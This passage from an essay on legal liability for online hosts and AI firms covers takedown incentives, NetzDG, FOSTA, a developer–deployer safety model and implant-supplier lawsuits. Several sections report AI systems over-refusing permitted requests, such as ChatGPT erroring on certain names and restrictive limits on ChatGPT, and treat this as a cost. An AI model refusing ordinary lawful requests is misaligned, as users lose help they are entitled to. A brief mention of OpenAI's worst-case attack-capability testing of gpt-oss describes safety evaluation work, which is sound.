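A can also test for the worst case before deciding whether to publish. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made a version that was as capable as possible of helping with biological and cyber attacks. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights. If the version had proved more dangerous, OpenAI could have delayed the release, published a weaker model or offered access only through its own servers. Those choices reduce the benefits of openness for A, and also for researchers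 and small companies that would have used the model harmlessly.

After publication, a download host has more options than A. It can require people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model, label copies that strangers have altered, and hide dangerous copies from its search results or delete them. These steps are cheap compared with training a model, but an organised group can get around them.

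In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

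## Do liable intermediaries block too much, and immune ones too little?

Civitai's ban came late. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women. The hosts' terms of service appeared to prohibit sexual deepfakes, but the hosts did little to enforce them. Popular models attracted visitors, and the women they imitated probably had little chance of winning damages from a host, whereas the payment companies behind Civitai's ban could cut off its income.

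Liability gives a host a reason to act sooner. But it can also lead the host to delete material that does more good than harm, because the host is liable for keeping unlawful material and usually not for deleting lawful material.

### When a host removes a post

Suppose a pupil writes on a study-notes website that a local tutoring company invents its exam results. The site's owner doesn't know whether this is true. The decision depends on five quantities:

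- *p*, the chance that the post is unlawful, in this case because the accusation is false
- *L*, what the host must pay if it keeps an unlawful post
- *b*, what the host itself earns by keeping the post
- *H*, the harm the post does if it is unlawful
- *B*, the post's benefit to everyone, including parents who were about to hire the company

The host removes the post when *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. Society gains from the removal only when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. Say *p* is 5%, *L* and *H* are both 1,000, *b* is 1 and *B* is 100. The host expects to lose 50 by keeping the post and 1 by removing it, so it takes the post down. Society then loses a benefit of 100 to avoid an expected harm of 50, so the post should have stayed.

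With these numbers, a post is worth removing only if the chance that it is unlawful is above *B*/*H*, or 10%. The host's own cut-off is *b*/*L*, which falls as its liability rises.

| Liability for an unlawful post | The host removes a post if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Removes posts between 0.1% and 10% that are worth keeping |
| 10 | 10% | None |
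| 0 | It never removes a post | Keeps posts above 10% that do more harm than good |

A liability of 10 leads the host to make the right decisions, but a tutoring company defamed by the post would recover only 1% of its loss. Lawmakers could instead keep the liability at 1,000 and charge the host 110 for each lawful post it removes. If a post had a 10% chance of being illegal, the host would then expect to lose 100 either way. Keeping it would cost 10% of 1,000, and removing it would cost 1 in lost income plus 90% of 110.

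The host could also check the accusation. If a check costs 5 and always reveals the truth, society gains 90 on average from it (95% of 100, minus the 5), compared with 50 if the host keeps the post unchecked. But the host would spend 5 for a 95% chance of keeping an income of 1, so it deletes the post without checking.

### Complaints about copyright

Under a notice rule, a host's liability is close to zero until somebody complains and then rises sharply, so a false complaint may be enough to get a lawful item removed. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of copyright notices in the United States. Most of the services said they removed material even when unsure the complaint was right. One provider that reviewed borderline cases described rejecting a complaint as "betting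 the company", and four services said they acted on every request.

American copyright law encourages this caution. A court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work, which may far exceed the harm, while the sender of a false complaint owes only provable losses. Many services' terms also rule out liability to their users for deleting lawful material. As the formula would predict, sites with loyal communities were more willing to resist bad complaints, since they had more to lose by annoying their members.

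Urban and colleagues, with a team of law students, also read a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the more than 108 million that Lumen, a public archive, had collected between May and October 2013. Of these, 28.4% were questionable, for example because fair use was a possible defence or the work was poorly described. In about one request in 25, the link led to something other than the work named. One complaint about a song by the singer Usher linked to a film called *House of Usher*. In a separate sample from Google Image Search, 70.2% of requests were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests in that sample, and without them the share was 36.8%.

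These are shares of requests, not of removals, and some of the questionable requests may have been valid. Almost all the requests in the main set concerned Google's web search, so the result may not hold for other services. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticises news reports that applied the figure of almost 30% to all piracy complaints. Google helped pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues write that no funder directed or reviewed it. Google also withheld some requests it had rejected, which would make the sample look better than the full set.

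Researchers have tested hosts more directly by sending them complaints they knew to be baseless. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists several such experiments. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay, by then out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven removed it. Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British and one American provider. The British provider deleted it without question, while the American one asked the sender for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable requests to several companies, and some even removed material he had not complained about.

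The experiments are small and old, but the researchers knew the complaints were false, so they didn't have to judge whether real complaints were valid. The Oxford comparison also suggests that a simple formality can deter a false complaint, although two providers are too few to establish this.

Appeals correct only some mistakes. In a 2020 French government survey, 13% of people who had shared other people's audio or video on platforms said they had had an upload blocked. Of those, 58% challenged the latest block and 56% of the challenges succeeded, so about a third got their upload back. Some of the 42% who didn't challenge the block may have had an equally good case. In an American survey of 1,296 people, only 34% said they would contest a removal they thought was wrong.

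Real complaints can also be mostly sound. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined requests to remove Israeli web pages from Google's search results. Among the requests that actually concerned copyright, at least 88% identified clear infringement and 5% probably did not. But two-thirds of all requests in their data concerned damage to someone's reputation, and most of those came from one abusive sender. The Stanford list's compiler, who used to handle removals at Google, notes that academics and advocates interested in free expression did many of these studies, and that there is much less data on hosts that fail to remove unlawful material.

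### Germany's fines for hate speech

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) exposed social networks with more than two million users to fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to delete posts that broke German criminal law, such as incitement to hatred. The law had no equivalent fine for deleting too much. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced it.

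Evidence of over-removal comes from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Its researchers tracked comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in summer 2023. Of the 1.28 million comments they collected, 43,497 disappeared, and they asked lawyers to assess deleted ones.

| | Lawful share of deleted comments, Facebook | Lawful share of deleted comments, YouTube |
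|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

On average, more than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion. The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG's fines may explain why Germany's figures are the highest. But its researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Platforms also remove legal spam and insults because their own rules forbid them. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that only 1.1% of deleted comments were illegal, the same share as on German YouTube, though Denmark had no law like NetzDG at the time.

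Other figures suggest that platforms did not delete content just because someone complained about it. According to a study for the Counter Extremism Project, Google and Twitter rejected roughly four-fifths of the complaints they received under the law in its first six months, while Facebook relied largely on its own standards. The liberal party FDP (2021) quotes Germany's justice ministry as concluding that systematic over-blocking was "mere speculation" until someone examined what the platforms had removed.

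The law seems to have reduced hateful talk. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) scored tweets about refugees with software that estimates roughly what share of people would find a text offensive. They compared users whose tweets had been especially offensive before the law with everyone else. After the fines took effect, the first group's scores fell by 19% relative to their earlier average. Scores for followers of the far-right party AfD fell by around 5%. Platforms covered by the law also gained about 8% more users than the researchers would have expected without it, perhaps because less hostile discussions attracted people.

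Offline, attacks on refugees fell more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook, by a further 1% for each standard deviation in followers per head. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues therefore think the law made attacks harder to organise. Comparing Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries, they estimate that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

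The software measured offensiveness, not illegality, so part of the 19% fall may come from lawful tweets that Twitter deleted or that people chose not to write. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that users talked more about censorship or avoided controversial politics, but they say a full assessment would have to include any loss of free speech. Deleting a lawful but vicious post could even be beneficial if the post helps to organise an attack.

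In *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, Griffin interviewed German civil society groups that worked with the targets of abuse. They thought NetzDG had done little to make hate speech rarer or less visible. Griffin also cites former Facebook employees' estimate that the company deleted around 5% of the hate speech on its site. A platform can delete many lawful comments and still miss most unlawful ones, because its filters and its users' complaints are both inaccurate.

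### When nobody can make the service pay

An experiment on X compares the two incentives. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist and posted them from ten accounts. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own policy against nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts. After three weeks, it had removed none of the images reported under its nudity policy.

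X risked liability if it ignored a copyright notice, but in 2024 no federal law required it to remove intimate images of adults, and Section 230 protected it from most claims over them. Different teams may also have handled the two kinds of report, and 50 images on one platform can't show how other companies behave. Still, the harmfulness of the pictures doesn't easily explain the difference. X may also have removed too much, since American copyright law generally doesn't protect images made by a machine without human authorship. It could have deleted 25 images over doubtful copyright claims while leaving up 25 that broke its own rules.

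The Take It Down Act has since given such reports legal force by requiring removal within 48 hours, and companies responded before anyone enforced it. As the duty took effect in May 2026, the game platform Roblox told the news site Indicator that it would add a direct way to report such images, though Snap's app still had no specific option for deepfakes. The study's lead author, Li Qiwei, expects the legal pressure to work but worries about "what else might come down along with it" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Because the act protects good-faith removals, a platform that deletes a lawful image loses only the income it would have earned from that image, the *b* in the formula.

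A duty also needs someone to enforce it. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes tests of the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal material that expert organisations reported through special channels. When ordinary users reported material, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess it. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the material up. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, also found that much reported content stayed online between April 2024 and July 2025. Platforms can owe everyone the same legal duty and still act only on complaints from people they expect to follow up.

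### FOSTA

Section 230 protected Backpage, the largest American website for sex adverts, from lawsuits by girls whom traffickers had sold through it. In 2017, a Senate inquiry reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that an advert offered a child and then published the rest of the advert. Congress responded in 2018 with FOSTA, which removed Section 230's protection against some sex-trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution.

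Craigslist, a classified adverts site, closed its whole US personals section, including ordinary dating adverts, two days after the Senate passed the bill. It said it could not risk its other services. In the formula's terms, the chance that any one advert was criminal may have been tiny, but the possible liability was enormous and the adverts earned the site little.

The benefit to trafficking victims is less clear. Federal authorities closed Backpage without FOSTA, seizing the site on April 6, 2018, five days before the bill became law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the seizure and the new law led many operators of such platforms to move them overseas. According to GAO, prosecutors had used FOSTA only once because it was new and older laws had worked well.

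Later research found similar results. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) summarises a study by Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith, which found that the number of sex adverts fell and then recovered, spread over more sites, many of them abroad but still open to American customers. Goldman has long opposed FOSTA, and a count of adverts doesn't show how many of the people advertised were forced into it by traffickers. In a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, people who sold sex said they had lost income and ways of screening out dangerous clients. The survey can't separate the effect of FOSTA from that of losing Backpage, because the two came within days of each other.

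The adverts could move abroad because a foreign website was almost as easy to reach. An open-weight model is at least as easy to move, but a company that sells a popular chatbot to Americans would find it harder to leave.

### Answers that never appear

A blocked answer leaves less evidence than a deleted post, because there is no uploader to complain. If the model gives a vague answer instead of refusing, the pupil who asked may not realise that a filter affected the answer. Links removed from search results can also go unnoticed, because section 512 does not require search engines to tell a website's owner about the removal. But the page remains online, and readers can reach it another way.

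AI firms have a commercial reason to avoid needless refusals. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and one needless refusal in a hundred makes a subscriber cancel a month early. Each needless refusal then costs the firm 20 cents on average. Answering is cheaper at the earlier example's legal cost of 5 cents per answer. If lawsuits were ten times as common, at one per 100,000 answers, the legal cost would rise to 50 cents and refusing would be cheaper, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 answers would cause no lawsuit.

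A firm can also give part of an answer. If a pupil writing a history essay asks how hunger strikers survived for weeks, the helper could explain what happened to them without giving quantities or a schedule that another child could copy. Suppose that, in the earlier example, leaving out such details cuts the chance of an unlawful result from 5% to 0.05% and keeps 80% of the benefits. The firm's expected liability falls to 0.5, less than its gain of 0.8, so it provides the partial answer. Society gains 79.5, more than the 50 it would gain from the full answer.

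Müller and Schwarz (2025), two of the economists who studied NetzDG, suggest something similar for social networks. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, they propose using language models to soften hateful wording instead of deleting the post. Rewriting someone's opinion raises its own objections, but a firm can adjust its own model's answer without altering anyone else's words.

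Outsiders can also measure a model's needless refusals, as OR-Bench did, though such tests rarely show whether fear of a lawsuit was the reason.

### AI firms under legal pressure

In an early example, users found around the start of December 2024 that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever its answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment complaint. OpenAI did not publicly explain either block, so the legal threat is only the most likely reason for Hood's. Blocking Hood's name stopped the false story, but it also stopped true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood.

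In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, which she called defamation. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it in a browser, saying it had never meant the model for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies, but website users lost access, even for harmless tasks such as editing a letter.

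Companies have also set age limits. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it, Character Technologies announced that under-18s would no longer be allowed open-ended conversations with its characters. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports, and the lawsuits probably mattered too. The ban protects teenagers from the kind of relationship that Garcia described, but it also blocks harmless uses, such as a 17-year-old practising French. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. Its later version of ChatGPT for teenagers avoids discussing sex and suicide, which could prevent some harm but might also leave a pupil's sincere question about contraception unanswered.

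AI companies also have a commercial reason not to block too much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He promised to relax the limits for adults. A social network would rarely have as strong a commercial reason to avoid wrongly deleting a single comment.

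Grok's change in Minnesota is the product change most closely tied to a particular law. If xAI restored the feature there while the state can't enforce its ban, that would be further evidence that liability caused the change. In the other cases, companies faced lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from politicians at the same time, and nobody has measured how many lawful requests they refused as a result.

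A liable firm is more likely to over-block when it sets the filter but earns only a small part of the income. Suppose an answer from the homework helper earns Firm C 0.9 and Firm B 0.1, and whichever of them is liable would owe 1,000 if the answer did harm. C would refuse a question once the chance of harm passed 0.09%, while B would refuse it at 0.01%. If B set the filter, C would lose pupils and might offer to take on some of B's liability in return for a looser one.

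## How do the other firms respond when one firm bears the liability?

If Firm B is liable for the homework helper's answers, Firm C may offer to share the risk in return for a looser filter, but other reactions are possible. Firm A might spend less on safety training if it knows the law obliges C to make up the difference. It might also charge C more, or refuse to sell to companies whose users are children. If A is liable instead, C might test less. A rule that makes one firm more careful can therefore make the product less safe or take it off the market.

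Hardly any AI liability rules are old enough for anyone to have measured how other firms respond. The available research consists of a mathematical model of AI firms and studies of older industries in which one party's liability suddenly rose or fell.

### When the developer leaves safety to the deployer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it for one kind of customer. The developer first raises the product's safety, a score with no natural unit, from zero to β₀. The deployer then raises it further, to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so sales bring in *r* × β₁. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the deployer receives the rest.

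Each firm pays for its own contribution to safety, and the cost rises with the square of the contribution, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for the developer and the deployer. Their profits are:

- Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The deployer then gains 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Adding an amount *x* costs it *x*², so its marginal cost is 2*x*, and it stops when 2*x* reaches 0.5, at *x* = 0.25. The developer knows the deployer will add 0.25 whatever the developer does, so it makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, less 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875.

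Now suppose a regulator bars the deployer from selling any product with a safety level below 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lowers its safety from 0.50 to 0.49 because the developer can now contribute nothing. The deployer must either give up the product or raise its safety from 0 to 0.49 alone, and it will choose to raise it because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer collects half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost.

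This strategy works only because the rule guarantees that the deployer will fill the gap in safety. Without the rule, the deployer would add only 0.25, so a developer that contributed nothing would get a product with a safety level of 0.25 and earn only 0.125.

A lower floor can reduce safety more. With a floor of 0.38, the developer earns 0.19 by contributing nothing, slightly more than the 0.1875 it would earn by contributing as before, and safety falls by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before, and the floor has no effect. With an equal revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than no floor. The harmful range would start just above 0.30 if the developer received 80% of the revenue, and at 0.45 if it received 20%.

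The figures below follow from the same formulas, with an equal split that the firms can't renegotiate.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
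| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for deployers alone does raise safety, which doubles if the finished product must reach a level of 1.0. However, the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer in the market and takes all the profit. It earns 0.41, compared with 0.25 when the regulator also requires it to contribute 0.5. In this model, a developer would therefore have a financial reason to lobby for strict duties on its customers but not on itself. The deployer would break even, so a small unexpected cost could drive it out of the market.

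With floors on both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns more than it did without regulation. A voluntary agreement to do the same would fail because the deployer would gain by breaking it. Once the developer had contributed its 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.25 if it raised safety to 1.0 as promised, but 0.3125 if it stopped at 0.75, and the developer would then be left with 0.125. Anticipating this, the developer never contributes the 0.5. The floors make both promises enforceable. A contract that specified a safety level might do the same if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it, but the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model can only agree on how to split the revenue.

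### Bargaining, performance and competition

A deployer that expected to earn 0.005 would probably ask for a bigger share. In the 2025 paper's example, the firms learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the split that gives them the largest combined profit. Yet that split raises the developer's share, to about 88% of the revenue, because a larger share gives it a reason to contribute again. The developer contributes 0.245, half of what the rule requires, and the deployer breaks even. Bargaining spreads the work more evenly in this case, but safety still ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than it would be without the rule.

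In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) also study a fuller version in which the firms can invest in performance, such as skill at summarising medical notes, as well as safety. They prove that some weak safety floor on the deployer will backfire whenever the cost of combining safety and performance is low enough for both firms to invest in both without regulation. They also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods they tried, but only for a narrow range of floors, and the loss of safety was modest. A wider range of rules made both firms richer.

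Most of the model's results are for one developer and one deployer. If C could choose among several developers, it might avoid one that left all the safety work to its customers, and Laufer and colleagues accept that competition could weaken the effect. If only homework helpers faced a safety rule and A left the safety work to them, A would also lose revenue from the fitness apps and recipe assistants that valued its safety training, unless it sold them a different version.

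Another assumption in the model is that C can pay to replace whatever A leaves out. A filter can sometimes replace training, but C can't retrain an AI model it reaches only through an API. If C can't meet the standard alone, A must contribute something or lose the sale.

The results depend on customers paying for safety. Parents who choose a homework helper may look at its price and its maths lessons and never learn how it answers questions about dieting. If safety brought in no revenue, neither firm would invest in it voluntarily, so a weak rule could not make matters worse. The risk of a weak rule backfiring is greatest in markets where customers already demand some safety, such as the market for hospital software.

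No one has yet documented an AI developer cutting its safety work because the law placed duties on deployers. Laufer and colleagues offer a comparison with Amazon, which relies on contractors for many deliveries. Journalists linked fatal crashes to those contractors and reported that Amazon's strict financial and management policies pressured them. Amazon denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible. The arrangement resembles the model because the larger company influences safety while the smaller one answers for it. But the case doesn't establish that Amazon would have put less pressure on its contractors if they had faced no legal duties.

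### Damages work differently from safety floors

Laufer explains the idea for general readers in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He compares a rule for deployers alone to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He also cautions that the model covers only minimum standards that the firms must meet to sell the product, so it can't help policymakers choose between liability, audits, taxes and other legal tools.

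Damages can have a different effect from a safety floor, even with the same formulas. Suppose the law makes the deployer pay 0.2 for every unit by which the product's safety falls short of 1.0. Each unit of safety is now worth 0.7 to the deployer (0.5 in revenue and 0.2 in damages avoided), so it adds 0.35 instead of 0.25. The developer still contributes 0.25. It gains nothing by cutting back, because the deployer would still add only 0.35. Safety therefore rises to 0.60.

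If the developer paid the damages instead, it would contribute 0.35 and the deployer 0.25, so safety would still be 0.60. If they split the damages equally, each would contribute 0.30, and safety would again be 0.60. Splitting the damages reduces the total cost of safety from 0.185 to 0.18, because two moderate efforts cost less than one large and one small. In this example, the choice of liable firm affects profits and costs but not the product's safety. This would not hold if one firm could improve safety much more cheaply than the other.

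Strict liability works much like such a charge, while negligence is closer to a floor, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts expected every homework helper to be equally safe whatever model it used, C would have to make up for any weakness in A's model, and A could do less safety work. If courts required only what a company like C could reasonably do with the model it had bought, A could no longer rely on C to make up for the weakness, but the weakness might remain and the family could lose its case against C. Under either approach, making A liable for defects in its own model would give it a reason to keep working on safety.

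### Five cents' worth of polymer

A liable supplier can also stop selling. The closest historical test of that reaction comes from medical implants, and it began with artificial jaw joints made by Vitek. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vitek's implant in 1983, and it quickly became popular with surgeons. A few years later, surgeons began to find broken implants and patients losing bone around them. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits.

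Patients then turned to DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019 draft) reports that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material and that DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from all of them. It faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $61,000 per lawsuit.

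The legal rule for suppliers of sound components therefore protected DuPont from damages, but the company still had to pay to prove that it owed none. Silicone suppliers were facing similar lawsuits over breast implants at the time. For decades, chemical companies had sold materials to implant makers with a warning that the makers must judge the materials' suitability themselves, but many suppliers now decided that a warning was not enough.

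DuPont stopped selling to manufacturers of permanent implants (those that stay in the body for more than 30 days). Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey a few years later, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed required each customer to provide a strong indemnity and prove it had the insurance or assets to honour it.

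Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why many suppliers left instead of raising their prices. If the values buyers place on a unit of material are spread evenly between nothing and $1, a supplier with no legal risk makes the most money by charging 50 cents, and half the buyers pay it. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of 40 cents, the best price rises to 70 cents and only 30% of buyers remain. Once the expected legal cost exceeds $1, no price that anyone would pay can cover it, so the supplier leaves.

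The chemical companies gave up almost no revenue by leaving the implant market. According to one estimate, polymer sales for implants were worth 0.005% of the revenue from other industries, or $50 for every $1 million. Implant makers had far more to lose. At a Senate hearing in 1994, an industry representative said that many materials had no alternative supplier. Where alternatives existed, finding and approving one was very expensive. Witnesses said that companies were stockpiling materials and diverting money from new products to secure supplies for existing ones.

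### The fall in implant patents

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo collected American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They used software to identify implants from the patents' text, searching for terms such as "implantable" together with "hip" or "stent". They then compared technology areas that had many implant patents to other medical device areas, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants, so the results do not simply reflect the failure of those products.

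The number of implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. For example, if implant patents had fallen from 100 to 80 a year while other device patents rose from 100 to 125, that would count as a 36% fall, because 80 is 36% less than 125. The decline began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers withdrew. It affected companies of all sizes and both valuable and less valuable patents. FDA records of device approvals also showed a decline in implants.

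Implant patents may also have fallen because the scandals made patients afraid of implants, or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. To check, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold implants to the same patients but could buy polymers more easily from foreign suppliers. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline.

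Patents for polymers, the chemical companies' own field, showed no significant decline, even at DuPont. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), the published version of the study, also finds a large fall in patents for implants and no significant effect on patents for polymers. The lawsuits targeted suppliers, but the loss of new inventions fell on their customers and perhaps on patients who would have benefited.

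We can't tell from a patent whether an invention would have helped or harmed people. Galasso and Luo estimate in their 2019 draft that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure doesn't subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused. The study also doesn't measure whether the remaining implants became safer.

Liability can also encourage invention. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, who found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. In an earlier study of their own, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, probably because doctors then had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. Liability makes safer products more valuable, and on average this seems to have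 outweighed the extra cost. In the implant case, liability discouraged invention because the suppliers could abandon a tiny market that depended on them.

### The 1998 exemption

Congress tried to bring the suppliers back with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the act, companies that supply raw materials or parts for implants aren't liable as long as they don't make or sell the implant and their materials meet the buyer's specifications. They can also ask a court to remove them from a lawsuit early, which addresses DuPont's problem of facing large legal bills even when it won.

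Implant patents began to recover relative to other devices four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative, since many other things could have changed in the meantime. Patenting did not rise above its old path afterwards, as it might have if companies had merely postponed their inventions in the early 1990s, so companies seem to have abandoned some of them.

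An equivalent law for AI would protect A if its model worked as described and A had no part in designing the homework helper. But an AI model is an unusual raw material. DuPont made no decisions about the shape or strength of a jaw joint, whereas A, in training its model to refuse some questions and answer others, has already made decisions about how the finished helper will respond to a child.

### Would AI developers walk away?

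Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. They expect large suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and when many of their customers are small companies likely to go bankrupt if sued. Both conditions fit A and C. Eric Goldman's warning that liable developers might stop supplying other companies therefore has some historical support.

But AI developers depend on their customers far more than DuPont depended on implant makers. Selling access to models is a large part of A's business, so A can't leave every market where someone might get hurt, though it could more easily leave a few small, risky ones. If toys brought in a tiny fraction of A's revenue and one injured child could cost it millions, A might ban the use of its models in all toys, including those with good safeguards. It might then do the same with homework helpers for teenagers.

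C could also replace A more easily than implant makers could replace DuPont. Changing the material in a heart valve can require years of tests, whereas PIRG's researchers needed only minutes to build a simulated AI toy on a new platform. If one developer left, another that faced less legal risk or was willing to accept more might take its place. A withdrawal might therefore do less damage to innovation, but it wouldn't necessarily protect children, because C might switch to an open-weight model from a developer beyond the reach of American courts and run it without a filter.

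The implant suits could not improve safety much either. DuPont won every trial, and no one showed that a different version of its polymer would have prevented the injuries. When the lawsuits drove it out of the market, society lost a supplier without gaining a safer material. A, by contrast, can retrain its model and reduce harm in many products at once. The implant study can't be used to estimate the size of that benefit, so it covers only the downside of liability for AI.

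The danger may be greater with AI in one respect. DuPont did not make jaw joints, so it gained no customers when implant makers ran short of materials. A, however, may have its own homework helper. If A stopped selling its model to C, pupils might switch to A's product, and A could cite fear of liability as a respectable reason for shutting out a competitor. The chemical companies' behaviour does not show how often that would happen.

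A's response would probably also depend on how predictable the liability was. DuPont faced hundreds of lawsuits over a product that had earned it almost nothing, and it couldn't know at the start what they would cost. If A knew that selling to C would bring expected damages of $20,000 a year, it could add that sum to C's bill. It might also offer a discount for age checks, since they would reduce its costs. Uncertain liability makes refusing the sale more attractive, because A can't tell whether any price is high enough.

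### Doctors who relied on the hospital

Liability for an upstream firm can also make the firm below it less careful. Some evidence comes from childbirth in American hospitals, where an injured patient can often sue both the doctor and the hospital. Many states cut back joint and several liability from the 1980s onwards, so doctors bore more of their own share of the damages and hospitals, which usually have more money, bore less of it.

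In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in state liability law. Complications of labour and procedures such as caesarean sections became less common where states limited joint liability, but more common where states reduced what a careless doctor could owe by capping damages for pain and suffering. Doctors seem to have taken more care when they expected to bear more of the cost of their own mistakes.

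In the homework chain, C is in the doctor's position and A is in the hospital's. If the family can recover everything from A, C may decide that testing the helper is not worth the money. Supporters of joint liability point out that A has a reason to supervise C. But hospitals had similar reasons to supervise their doctors, and the births study suggests that this did not fully replace the doctors' own incentive to be careful.

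The comparison has limits. Obstetricians earn fees for many procedures, so the law was only one influence on how they delivered babies. They also have careers to protect and generally carry insurance, whereas a start-up with few assets might ignore a large share of liability as easily as a small one. A hospital can watch its own wards, but A may know almost nothing about C's product. If A supervises less well than a hospital, shifting the cost to A could weaken safety more than the births study suggests.

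### Pilots of old aircraft

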